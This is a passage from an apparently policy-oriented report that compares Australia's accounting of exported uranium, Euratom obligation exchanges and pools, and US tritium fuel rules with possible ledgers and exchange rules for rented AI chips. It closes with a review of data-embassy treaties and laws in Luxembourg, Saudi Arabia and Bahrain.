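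This double counting is harmless because each obligation is a set of conditions, and a batch can be subject to several sets at once, whereas a ship can have only one flag. Supplier accounts are useful for deciding whose consent is needed, but adding them up would not give a world total. Any ledger that attributed compute to states would have to deal with this problem.

### Who reports to whom

The companies that hold AONM keep detailed records and report to their national authority, which in the United States is the Department of Energy. Euratom fills this role for all 27 members of the EU. These authorities send ASNO requests for consent, documents for each transfer and receipt, and regular reports on AONM holdings.

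When uranium moves from Canada to France, ASNO can therefore compare what one side reports sending with what the other reports receiving. If the figures differ, it settles the discrepancy with its counterparts. It also calculates for itself how much material the plants should have lost in processing, how much uranium the reactors should have consumed, and how much plutonium they should have produced.

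The process starts when the uranium leaves Australia. ASNO's *Output 1.3*, a chapter of its annual report for 2021–22, counts 40 shipments of uranium concentrate in 2021. ASNO took an average of 2.1 days to approve each one. It notified the authorities in the receiving country of each shipment, and they confirmed that each one arrived. ASNO also notified the IAEA of the exports.

How much ASNO sees of later movements depends partly on which countries each agreement covers. While Britain was under the Euratom agreement, uranium sent there from the EU for deconversion (turning depleted uranium gas into a more stable form) counted as an internal transfer. Britain came under its own agreement on 1 January 2021, and that year ASNO's table of transfers had a new entry for 841 t sent to Britain for deconversion.

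In return, Australia tracks the foreign-obligated material on its own territory and sends each partner an annual account. At the end of 2021 this material included 1,195 grams of plutonium, about 2.6 t of depleted uranium and more than 10 t of heavy water. Heavy water, which some reactors use, is not nuclear material, but suppliers can attach obligations to it, as they can to equipment and technology.

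IAEA safeguards are a separate system for checking whether a state has diverted any nuclear material from peaceful use, so the IAEA generally has no need to record which country the material came from. DFAT mentions limited exceptions, for example under some agreements with states outside the NPT. IAEA inspectors visit plants and check them against the state's declarations, while ASNO works mainly from reports, shipping papers and meetings with its counterparts. ASNO can identify from its accounts what share of a stock is Australian-obligated, but it relies on the IAEA for assurance that the stock exists.

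### The quantities

In mid-1987 Australia was tracking 23,017 t under 10 agreements. By the end of 2021 the figure was 229,293 t:

| Type of AONM | Tonnes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depleted uranium | 143,508 | 63% |
| Natural uranium | 34,662 | 15% |
| Uranium inside enrichment plants | 30,342 | 13% |
| Low-enriched uranium | 20,553 | 9% |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 227 | 0.1% |
| Separated plutonium | 1.5 | less than 0.001% |

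ASNO concluded that all of it was in peaceful use and satisfactorily accounted for. Only the EU and Japan held any of the separated plutonium.

Australia had exported 231,226 t by then, so reactors had consumed less than 1% of everything it had ever sold. Australia still accounts for the rest, and the total keeps growing. ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* gives a higher figure of 238,741 t. Uranium producers pay an annual charge towards ASNO's work, including an amount for future tracking, because ASNO must keep tracking each shipment long after the mining company has been paid. The network now has 25 agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan, and ASNO's *Annual Report 2024-25* again has a chapter on managing them.

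The country that first receives Australia's uranium may not be the one that uses it. In 2021 Canada received 76% of Australia's uranium concentrate exports, the United States 13% and the EU 11%. ASNO explains that commercial factors, such as the capacity of conversion plants, decide where the uranium goes first. Much of what arrives in Canada will eventually generate electricity in other countries, just as chips in Norway can run computations for a company in China.

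Obligations can also continue after relations worsen. Australia has banned transfers of its uranium to Russia since 2014, when Russia announced its annexation of Crimea, but Russia was still listed as holding Australian-obligated depleted uranium at the end of 2021. Australia's conditions still apply to that material, but without Russia's help Australia would have as much trouble removing it as the lessors had with their aircraft.

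### Can an account keep uranium out of weapons?

Critics have long objected that this is only bookkeeping, because if nobody can trace the atoms, nobody can promise that Australian atoms do not end up in a bomb. DFAT accepts that there is no practical way to label atoms by country, but argues that the agreements aim to ensure AONM adds nothing to any military programme. By its reasoning, even if a country mixed Australian uranium with its own and later withdrew some of the mixture for military use, the Australian uranium would not have increased the quantity or quality of the material the military got. DFAT added in 2000–01 that the nuclear-weapon states eligible for Australian uranium had stopped producing fissile material for weapons.

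The 100 t batch supports this answer. Of the 10.85 t of enriched uranium, 7.6 t is not Australian-obligated. If no other supplier has placed conditions on that 7.6 t either, the government could withdraw all of it for its military without breaking any agreement. Without the Australian purchase, the government would have had 70 t of feed and the same 7.6 t of product. The purchase therefore doesn't change how much the government may withdraw for its military, regardless of which atoms the military receives.

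But a country that buys Australian uranium for its power stations can save its own for weapons, and DFAT's answer does not address this. Suppose its power stations need 3.25 t of the product. Without the Australian uranium, they would have used part of the other 7.6 t, leaving about 4.3 t for the military. With it, the military could have the whole 7.6 t. The accounts would still balance, and Australia could correctly report that all its material was in peaceful use.

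This objection is stronger when the buying country is making weapons material and is short of uranium. It was weak for sales to the United States or Britain, but has more force for India, which has nuclear weapons and little uranium of its own. Even there, an Australian refusal would have limited effect while other countries are selling. The Canadian company Cameco supplied India under a five-year contract from 2015, and in March 2026 it agreed to supply nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026).

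Measurement error is a separate weakness. Nobody weighs the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod, so the 227 t in Australia's account depends on calculations of what reactors produce. A 1% error would be 2.3 t, enough for more than 280 bombs at 8 kg each. Such an error would not mean that any plutonium is missing. The plutonium is inside highly radioactive fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one.

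Separated plutonium is harder to keep track of, because it can be a liquid or a powder and a plant can lose small amounts in its pipes. A 1% error in 1.5 t is 15 kg, almost enough for two bombs. ASNO deals with discrepancies by reconciling its figures with those of its counterparts, normally by visiting them. The pandemic stopped these visits until May 2022, when they resumed with trips to the United States and Canada. ASNO's finding for 2021 therefore rested on paperwork and online meetings more than usual. Careful reconciliation can find a wrong entry, but it probably cannot detect a theft smaller than the error in the original measurements. Detecting such a theft requires guards, seals and inspectors at the plant.

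### How closely must India report?

The agreement with India tested how much reporting Australia could do without. Australia had long refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, but it began negotiating with India, which is not a member, in 2012 and signed an agreement in September 2014.

John Carlson, who headed ASNO and its predecessor from 1989 to 2010, warned in a piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that Australia might be unable to keep track of what happened to uranium it supplied to India. The Strategist, an Australian security journal, published the objection that the agreement let India reprocess the uranium and extract plutonium without accounting for it directly to Australia, whereas the EU and Japan, the only customers then allowed to reprocess, had to report. The agreement also had no provision for Australia to get material back if India misused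 it.

Ronald Walker, a former Australian diplomat and chairman of the IAEA, said the agreement "drastically changes longstanding policy". The Guardian's *Australian uranium ‘could end up in India’s nuclear weapons program’* (2015) reported that he thought the agreement differed substantially from Australia's 23 other uranium export deals.

Besides requiring peaceful use, Australia claimed rights over particular material, such as the right to consent to its transfer. Without India's reports on which part of its stock was AONM, Australia would have had trouble showing which material those rights covered, because IAEA accounts are not designed to provide that information. A reasonable argument against the reports was that they might add little to checks on peaceful use, since the uranium could go only to Indian facilities under IAEA safeguards, where inspectors would already be watching for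 diversion.

Tilemann recounts that Parliament's treaties committee spent ten months on the agreement before reporting on 8 September 2015. It recommended that sales wait until India had met conditions on its nuclear regulator, routine inspections and plans for decommissioning reactors. The government had to consider this advice. The agreement came into force that November, but India did not become a regular customer.

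Australia's supply of uranium to India was held up by the administrative arrangement, in which two authorities settle how they will account for the material. Australia's treaties with the Philippines and Egypt had entered into force in the 1980s, but neither was operating in 2000–01 because no arrangement had been concluded under them. India and Australia concluded an arrangement but could not put it into effect. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that "there wasn't agreement fully on reporting-related issues", in The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India*. ABC News' *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to concern that India could use the uranium for weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since reports from India were one of the main ways Australia could address that concern.

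ASNO listed India among the holders of Australian-obligated natural uranium at the end of 2021, so at least a little had reached India by then.

The two governments signed a working arrangement on 9 July 2026, after almost two years of talks on reporting. Companies can now negotiate contracts, according to The Wire's *India, Australia Unlock Uranium Trade After 11-Year Wait*, although neither prime minister gave quantities or a starting date. Misri said both sides were satisfied with the rules on accounting and reporting. Australia's administrative arrangements are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether India agreed to report more or Australia agreed to accept less.

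## Euratom pools, obligation exchanges and a ledger for compute

Australia has a single agreement with Euratom, which acts for all 27 European Union countries. Plants in these countries mix Australian uranium with other material and send it across borders, but the accounts must still record how much is under Australian conditions. Cloud operators would face much the same task if they had to keep a supplier state's conditions attached to chips.

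### One party for 27 countries

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2011)243* (2011) sets out the proposed text of the agreement that Australia and Euratom signed that September. The parties are Australia and "the Community", which means Euratom as a legal body and the territories its treaty covers.

Suppose 30 t of Australian-obligated uranium arrives at a French conversion plant. It can go on to a Dutch enrichment plant, a German fuel factory and a Swedish reactor without new consent from Australia, because neither party may use the agreement to impede free movement within the Community. Sending it outside the Community requires Australia's written consent, unless the destination is on Australia's list of approved countries. Enriching it to 20% or more requires consent even inside the Community.

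The members share the risk of a breach as well as the freedom to move nuclear material. If one of them breaks a material provision, Australia can suspend cooperation with the whole Community, though it must first consult and allow time for a remedy. It can then demand the return of its nuclear material. The main conditions still apply after the agreement ends, for as long as the nuclear material remains usable.

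The United States also deals with Euratom as one party. US law requires a framework agreement before the United States can export reactors or reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the Euratom agreement replaced earlier ones, including those with individual member states, and took over the inventories recorded under them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists a first term from 12 April 1996 to 12 April 2026, with rolling five-year extensions.

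A country that leaves the bloc has to move its entries to a new account. The UK government's agreement with Australia (2018) therefore covers material previously under the Euratom agreement, if both governments agree to include it.

### What the operators record

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the plant operators' accounting duties. It replaced Regulation 302/2005 and has applied since 6 July 2025, although some of the old reporting forms stay in use until October 2028. The European Commission (2025) said the old rules were becoming less effective, mostly because of technological progress and changes in the nuclear industry.

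Operators must report every change in their stock each month and give the material a code for each supplier's obligation. They may physically mix material with different codes unless an agreement forbids it. Once a year they count their physical stock and compare it with their books. If an export needs another country's consent, the shipment must wait until the Commission confirms that the country has consented. If a company from outside the Community controls a plant, the plant's local managers must carry out all these duties.

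Britain has similar rules. The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) lists seven codes:

| Code | Conditions on the material |
| --- | --- |
| A | United States |
| C | Canada |
| D | Canada and the United States, for Canadian material enriched in the US |
| S | Australia |
| T | Australia and the United States, for Australian material enriched in the US |
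| P | Other material supplied for peaceful use only |
| N | None of these, but still under British safeguards |

The combined codes avoid the double counting that comes from adding up supplier accounts. A British operator that receives Australian uranium enriched in America records it once, under code T, so the quantities under all the codes must add up to the physical stock.

### Exchanges, substitutions and pools

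An obligation exchange moves conditions between two quantities of material without moving the material. Suppose that plant X holds 10 t of enriched uranium under code S and plant Y holds 10 t of the same quality under code N. A customer of plant Y has a contract for 4 t of Australian-obligated uranium. Under the British guidance, an exchange would work as follows:

1. The plants apply to the energy department and the nuclear regulator. They give a reason, such as avoiding transport, and describe both batches, including their owner, location, weight, enrichment, form and end use.
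2. Officials check that the batches are equivalent and consult Australia if appropriate.
3. On the agreed date, both plants change their records. Plant X now has 6 t under S and 4 t under N, while plant Y has 4 t under S and 6 t under N.

The total under Australian conditions is still 10 t. A substitution uses the same principle, but one batch stands in for another only temporarily.

Pool accounting suits a plant that handles material from many suppliers and would gain little from tracking each batch. When uranium arrives under code S, which marks Australian-obligated material, the operator removes the code, reports the removal and adds the quantity to Australia's balance in the pool. When uranium leaves, the operator assigns it a code and deducts the quantity from the matching balance. If a pool receives 30 t under S and 70 t under N, then ships 20 t under S, it has 10 t of Australian-obligated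 uranium left. Euratom's rules require operators to get permission to run a pool, know the total for each code at all times and report those totals every month.

Several conditions prevent such swaps from leaving a supplier with worse material. Batches must belong to the same category, so a plant cannot move Australia's conditions from enriched uranium to depleted uranium. Officials compare enriched uranium by its uranium-235 content and natural uranium by its total uranium content. For plutonium they also need the isotopic composition, which affects how much energy it can produce. They also consider whether material has been in a reactor. When an Australian Senate committee examined the practice, exchanges usually had to stay within one jurisdiction, such as Euratom, and no international exchange of Australian-obligated material had taken place (Parliament of Australia).

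Obligation exchanges are routine in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 817 between October 2003 and November 2015 (*Nuclear Material*, 2016). Commercial facilities made 802 of them, mainly to give customers uranium with the obligations they wanted and to avoid transport. One company told GAO that its plant "could not operate" without them. The two facilities in an exchange both report it to a national database, which checks that their entries match.

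The database did not prevent overdrafts. Some plants promised customers more obligated uranium than they had, expecting later deliveries to cover the difference. Officials knew of 17 facilities that had carried negative balances, most of them because of short reporting delays. But one plant was overdrawn for 18 months, through three reconciliations, after attaching too many obligations to its shipments. It corrected the balance with another exchange.

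Annual reports to foreign partners usually contain only national totals and do not list exchanges, so a supplier might not notice such an error at one plant. GAO found the exchange data generally reliable but recommended clearer rules on when facilities may have negative balances.

### When a swap gets round a veto

In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German nuclear company Nukem had used flag swaps to avoid Australia's controls, particularly its right of consent to enrichment above 20%. John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible, replied that they had met the relevant conditions. An exchange within Euratom had put the uranium under US safeguards, while an equivalent quantity remained under Australian ones. The Senate committee thought it would need much more evidence to conclude that equivalence let Australian-obligated material into military programmes.

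Kerin's reply explains why the books balanced, but it also confirms that a company could enrich uranium above 20% without Australia's consent once the Australian label had moved elsewhere. This makes little difference if the company could easily have bought other uranium for the purpose, but it matters more when unlabelled uranium is scarce, because the swap then gives the company a supply it could not otherwise get.

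On Euratom's current application form, applicants give a justification for the exchange and the use planned after it. An official can therefore see when an applicant wants to remove a label shortly before doing something the supplier might forbid. The regulation does not make this a ground for refusal in itself, so the outcome depends largely on the conditions in each supplier's agreement.

### Uranium for American tritium

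The United States has worked hard to find uranium with the right label for producing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the country has to keep making it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, makes it by putting rods containing lithium into reactors that also generate electricity.

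The tritium comes from lithium, and the reactor fuel only supplies the neutrons. The Department of Energy still requires that the fuel carry no peaceful-use commitment to a foreign country. This condition covers every stage of the fuel's production, so uranium from an American mine cannot be used to make tritium if a plant enriches it with European technology.

The legal basis for this is mixed. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) examined three agreements on foreign enrichment technology in the United States. Only one, on an Australian laser process, explicitly covers by-products such as tritium, and it probably forbids making tritium for weapons. The other two do not mention by-products. State Department officials favoured reading these as a prohibition too, because that fitted US policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. They also worried about setting a precedent for countries that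 might want to use purchased uranium for military purposes. Australia's agreements with Euratom and Britain avoid this uncertainty by defining military purposes to include producing tritium for weapons.

The United States lost its last source of newly enriched unobligated uranium in May 2013, when a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, stopped enrichment. The European company Urenco's plant in New Mexico provides about a third of the enrichment US commercial reactors need, but all its output is obligated. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) also describes 16 American centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio, that cannot produce unobligated uranium in their present form because they contain a foreign part.

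Flag swaps have helped the remaining stock last longer. In 2014 and 2015, three fuel companies each made such a swap to preserve unobligated uranium for TVA. A swap could make uranium acceptable for tritium production without moving or physically changing it.

The government is also diluting highly enriched uranium left over from the weapons programme. In 2014 it expected its unobligated fuel for tritium production to last through 2027. By the time of GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the estimate had moved to about 2038 to 2041, and it has since moved to the early 2040s. New enrichment for national security, including fuel for naval reactors and tritium production, could cost about $140 billion through 2105.

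An accounting label can therefore have expensive consequences even for a nuclear-weapon state that has the material on its own territory. But the United States chose to follow a strict reading of its promises, partly because it wanted other countries to do the same, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government wanted to break its promises, as Russia did with the leased aircraft.

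### Two ledgers for rented chips

Obligation accounting suggests two kinds of ledger for compute. A supplier ledger would record where chips are and attach the supplier state's conditions to them. A tenant ledger would attribute the chip-hours a tenant reserves to the tenant's state.

The table shows both applied to the standard rental, in which a subsidiary of a State D company rents 6,000 of the 10,000 chips in State C. The entries in the tenant ledger assume that the treaty treats the parent company as the tenant.

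| | Supplier ledger | Tenant ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Chips | Chip-hours |
| Entry for the standard rental | 10,000 chips under State A's conditions | 12.96 million chip-hours charged to State D |
| Effect | State A can set rules and refuse consent | State D uses up part of its allowance |
| End of the entry | When the chip is scrapped or State A releases it | None, because it records past use |
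| Nuclear equivalent | Obligation codes | None |

The nuclear system provides only the supplier ledger. All the British codes describe conditions on the material, and none identifies the country that benefits from using it. When a Swedish reactor burns Australian-obligated fuel, Sweden does not use up a national uranium allowance. If the power station sells electricity to Denmark, no entry moves to Denmark. A treaty that copied obligation accounting would therefore give State A a say over the chips but would not count any chip-hours against State D.

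If the standard rental were treated like nuclear material, the cloud operator's managers in State C would keep the records, even though the company is from State B. They would report to State C's authority, which would send State A an annual total. If that total followed the usual nuclear practice, State A would learn that State C held 10,000 of its chips, but not that a company from State D was using 6,000 of them.

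State A would not automatically have a veto over the tenant either, because none of Australia's main rights of consent covers a change of customer at the same site. State A would have to add a condition on who may rent the chips, as the United States has begun to do for remote access to chips already abroad. The closest nuclear precedent is the limit on enrichment, because it restricts what a company may do with material that stays in place.

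The same problem would arise if State C belonged to a computing bloc modelled on Euratom. State A could make one agreement with the whole bloc, and operators could move chips between members after updating their records. But an outside tenant could use the chips over a network without moving any across the bloc's border. Unless the agreement treated such a rental as an export, the member with the weakest controls could rent to a tenant that State A had tried to exclude.

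### When the job moves to identical chips

Suppose State A has consented to the tenant's training run at Site 1, on condition that the cloud operator keeps records of it. The operator also has 6,000 identical chips at Site 2 in State C, which carry no conditions. After 40 days, the operator needs to repair the cooling for the tenant's chips at Site 1, so it moves the job to Site 2 for the remaining 50 days.

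State A's conditions would not follow the job by themselves. The obligated chips would stand idle at Site 1 while the unobligated chips at Site 2 did the work. The operator could apply for an exchange with a form based on Euratom's:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| From | Site 1, State C |
| To | Site 2, State C |
| Date | End of day 40 |
| Quantity | 6,000 H100 chips at each site |
| Condition of the chips | Same network speed, similar age |
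| Obligation to move | State A |
| Reason | Cooling repairs at Site 1 |
| Use after the exchange | Continue the approved training run at Site 2 |

The supplier ledger would then change as follows, with A for State A's conditions and N for none:

| Day | Event | Site 1 | Site 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Opening count | 10,000 A | 6,000 N |
| 40 | Exchange of obligations | 4,000 A, 6,000 N | 6,000 A |
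| 90 | End of rental | 4,000 A, 6,000 N | 6,000 A |

State A still has conditions on 10,000 chips, and they now cover the ones doing the work. The tenant ledger needs no exchange, because State D's charge depends on use:

| Days | Place | Calculation | Charged to State D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | Site 1 | 6,000 × 24 × 40 | 5.76 million chip-hours |
| 41–90 | Site 2 | 6,000 × 24 × 50 | 7.20 million chip-hours |
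| Total | | | 12.96 million chip-hours |

If Site 2 were in another country, State D's charge would be the same, but the exchange would become international and probably need State A's specific consent.

An operator could also use an exchange to escape State A's conditions, much as *Der Spiegel* alleged in the Nukem case. Suppose State A withdraws its consent on day 40, while the job is still at Site 1. The operator could ask to move the obligations to idle chips at Site 2 and continue the job where it is. State A should refuse, and could cite the use stated on the form as its reason. But the operator could still move the job to the unobligated chips at Site 2, which State A never controlled. State A's veto is therefore effective only to the extent that equivalent chips free of its conditions are scarce.

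An exchange would also be too slow for a managed cluster, where software may move jobs between chips at any time, so a pool would suit it better. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 obligated and 2,500 unobligated chips, and a tenant reserves 2,000. If the operator may choose the labels, it can label all 2,000 as unobligated and avoid State A's conditions. Under proportionality, 80% of the tenant's chips, or 1,600, would count as obligated. A compute treaty should probably use proportionality here and apply State A's conditions to the whole of any job with an obligated share, because an operator cannot stop 80% of a training run and let the rest produce the same model.

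### Hours that leave nothing to count

Because uranium lasts, inspectors can still visit nearly all of what Australia has exported, which makes errors in the accounts easier to find later. A chip-hour is gone once it is used, so inspectors who arrive after the rental can count the chips but must rely on bills, logs and records of power use to work out the hours.

They could at least check whether the accounts balance. Sites 1 and 2 together have 16,000 chips, which gives them a capacity of 34.56 million chip-hours over 90 days. If State D's charge is 12.96 million and other customers at Site 1 used 8.64 million, the remaining 12.96 million should have been idle. Power records showing both sites running at full load throughout would reveal a discrepancy, but not which customer had used the unaccounted-for hours.

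Nuclear reporting deadlines would also be much too slow to enforce a ceiling on training runs. Under Euratom's normal timetable, a change on the first day of a 30-day month may not appear in a report until 45 days later. In that time, which is half the standard rental, a tenant could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling more than tenfold. An 18-month overdraft like the one GAO found could span six such rentals in a row. A tenant ledger would need daily or even hourly entries, and the operator should check the balance before starting a job.

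### Chips of different quality

An exchange between identical H100s is easy to assess. If Site 2 had newer chips, the treaty would need a conversion rate. The rate could be based on peak operations per second, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counted as two H100s. This is similar to comparing enriched uranium by its uranium-235 content.

However, peak speed leaves out much of what makes a cluster useful. Chips with little memory or slow connections may be poor substitutes for better ones when training a large model, even if their combined peak speed is the same. Two clusters with identical chips may also differ in usefulness if one has a much better network. A conversion rate that ignored these differences would let an operator move State A's conditions to hardware that nobody wanted for training.

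Euratom already has a unit that gives more weight to more sensitive material. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, an "effective kilogram" is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne enriched to 5% and 100 kg enriched to 50% both contain 50 kg of uranium-235, but the first counts as 2.5 effective kilograms and the second as 25. Euratom uses the unit to decide, among other things, which shipments need advance notice.

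A compute treaty could similarly give extra weight to chips in large, closely connected clusters. Agreeing on the formula would be difficult because each government would want its own hardware to count for less. For exchanges, a safer rule would require the same chip model, a comparable network and similar remaining life.

### Do the conditions extend to the trained model?

Australia's conditions cover plutonium produced from its uranium. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Australian rule is a weak precedent for extending State A's conditions to the weights of a model trained on its chips, because plutonium forms from uranium atoms in the fuel and no part of a chip ends up in the weights. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which processes material without becoming part of it.

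Nuclear agreements also have rules for material produced with obligated equipment, but they differ on how much the equipment must have contributed. The Euratom agreement with Australia covers nuclear material if obligated equipment was "wholly responsible" for producing, processing or using it. Australia's agreement with Britain requires only a "direct and substantial connection". The centrifuges at Piketon fail the American test because of one foreign part.

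These tests would give different results for a model trained partly on State A's chips and partly on chips without conditions. Suppose the job had moved to Site 2 after 40 days and no obligations had been exchanged. State A's chips would have supplied 44% of the chip-hours. The model would fall outside a rule that covered only models trained entirely on those chips, but it would probably meet a test of substantial connection. Under a rule as strict as the one applied to the centrifuges, a single obligated chip might be enough to bring the model under State A's conditions.

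Proportionality is little help with the resulting model. A plant can set aside 30% of a quantity of plutonium, but 44% of a model would not work on its own. The parent in State D could also copy the whole model to its own servers. Nuclear accounts rely on a shipment leaving less material behind. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so a conservation check could not detect the extra copy.

State A could instead require the weights to stay at the approved site, or ban particular uses of the model. Australia's agreements with Euratom and Britain take the second approach to tritium, forbidding its production for weapons rather than accounting for it. A ban on uses would remove the need to calculate State A's share of a model, but once the weights had reached State D, enforcement would depend on State D's cooperation. The treaty would also have to specify whether the ban covered later models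 trained on the first model's output. Australia's agreement with Euratom covers "all generations" of nuclear material produced by irradiation, but inspectors can measure the physical quantity from which each generation comes.

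## Digital embassies and agreements on who governs hosted servers

A host state can agree to let another state's authority apply to servers in its territory. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017. People call these arrangements data embassies or, when the servers run live services as well as storing backups, digital embassies. Governments designed them for computers, so they are a closer comparison for rented chips than aircraft, ships or uranium are. But the first ones protected a government's own records, so it was already clear which state was behind the tenant.

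### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Cyberattacks in 2007 exposed Estonia's dependence on its digital services, and it later decided to keep essential records abroad. The data centre in Betzdorf holds Estonia's land, population and business registers and its state gazette, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Euronews (2019) put the cost at €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

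The treaty's full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Article 1 defines the premises as a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides, and the equipment as assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data. Under Article 2, Luxembourg supplies the space in working order, charges rent and lets Estonia's representative in.

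Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable", so Luxembourg may not search or seize them. None of its officials, including police and judges, may enter without Estonia's approval. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that threatens safety and needs immediate action. Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the premises as well as it protects itself. According to the government's commentary, this means NATO standards of physical security.

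Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats the data as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable, and lets Estonia encrypt its communications. Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law. If the two states cannot settle a dispute about these terms, Article 8 sends it to three arbitrators. Article 9 allows amendments only if both states agree.

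The agreement has no end date. Under Article 10, either state can terminate it with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If it is unclear who that is, Luxembourg must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. This provision would matter if another country occupied Estonia.

The treaty does not go as far as Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, suggested when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". International and EU law govern it, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. According to the commentary, the data centre is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, and the treaty gives no immunity to people. Luxembourg could presumably prosecute an Estonian technician for a crime in the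 server room, although its police would need Estonia's permission to look for evidence there.

### Monaco's version

Monaco signed a similar agreement on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco wanted a secure site at least 150 km from its own territory. The text, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), follows the Estonian one with some changes:

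| | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may enter without special permission | Estonia's authorised representative | Monaco's representatives, authorised agents and judicial authorities |
| Remote access to the data by Luxembourg's officials | No separate rule | Only with Monaco's consent |
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process | Immune from seizure to enforce a judgment |
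| Joint supervision of the agreement | None | Commission that meets once a year |
| Notice to terminate | 24 months | 12 months |

Luxembourg must also normally give Monaco six months' warning before it sells the premises or changes the company that manages them.

Access for Monaco's judges is the most significant change. A state normally needs another state's consent to investigate in that state's territory, and Monaco appears to have that consent in advance. But its judges are not obliged to use it. The joint commission checks whether both governments are following the agreement, not what the servers do.

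### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

A Saudi draft law would extend the idea to companies. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), the Saudi regulator, published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. A hub would be a data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically separate part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Of the three types of hub, one is for foreign governments and two are meant to attract large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world (CST, 2025).

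| Hub | Who runs it | Who uses it | Law over a private customer's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | A foreign government, called the guest country | That government | None, because it has no private customers |
| Extended | An operator, under a treaty between the guest country and Saudi Arabia | The operator and its subscribers | The guest country's |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | Its customers | That of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |

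If a Kenyan company stored data in an extended hub that runs under a treaty with France, French law would apply. In a virtual hub, Kenyan law would apply, provided Saudi Arabia had approved Kenya.

It is less clear whose law would govern the computing. In an extended hub, the guest country's law covers the operator's services, which should include renting out chips. The rule for virtual hubs covers "customer content", which Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that customers store, send or process. A tenant's training code and finished model would probably qualify, but the list doesn't include the use of the chips. Saudi Arabia could therefore argue that foreign law governs the model while its own law governs the machines that trained it.

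The foreign state's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over customer content. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) expects Saudi authorities to help enforce those courts' orders. But Saudi Arabia could act if it reasonably thought that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state. Its Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement on national security grounds, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. After a virtual hub closed, its legal protections would last another 120 days so that customers could move. In that time, the 6,000 chips in the standard rental could provide 17.28 million chip-hours.

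The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Bahrain has such a law, Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, which lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud facilities. Data there can remain under Swiss law, for example. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a host can introduce such a statute faster than it can negotiate a treaty. The host can probably also repeal one faster, and without the foreign state's agreement.

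### From stored records to AI computing

The Forum's paper, written with the consultancy Bain, also contains a framework for digital embassies, which it defines to include computing as well as storage. The framework has five parts: political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. It is non-binding and meant to help governments negotiate bilateral agreements.

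Some of its advice would be useful for supervising AI. It suggests safety evaluations of AI systems and an independent body, perhaps a joint commission, to review audit results and telemetry (readings sent automatically by the machines). Telemetry could support an account of chip-hours. But the framework also recommends letting guests encrypt everything without giving intermediaries the keys, which would make it harder for the host state to learn what a tenant was training.

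The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) sorts such arrangements into four tiers, from backups at the bottom to AI computing at the top. It describes the upper tiers as less tested and government demand for them as uncertain. It warns that a host's legal guarantees may not protect the guest against an embargo, a provider that cuts off access or a shortage of computing capacity. Estonia avoids some of this risk because it owns its equipment. A government that rented AI chips would depend on the cloud operator and the supplier state as well as the host.

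G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was pitching digital embassies to foreign governments in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). G42 describes a system called Greenshield that applies the same security and access rules across AI clusters in North America, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The legal side of a digital embassy depends on agreements between governments.

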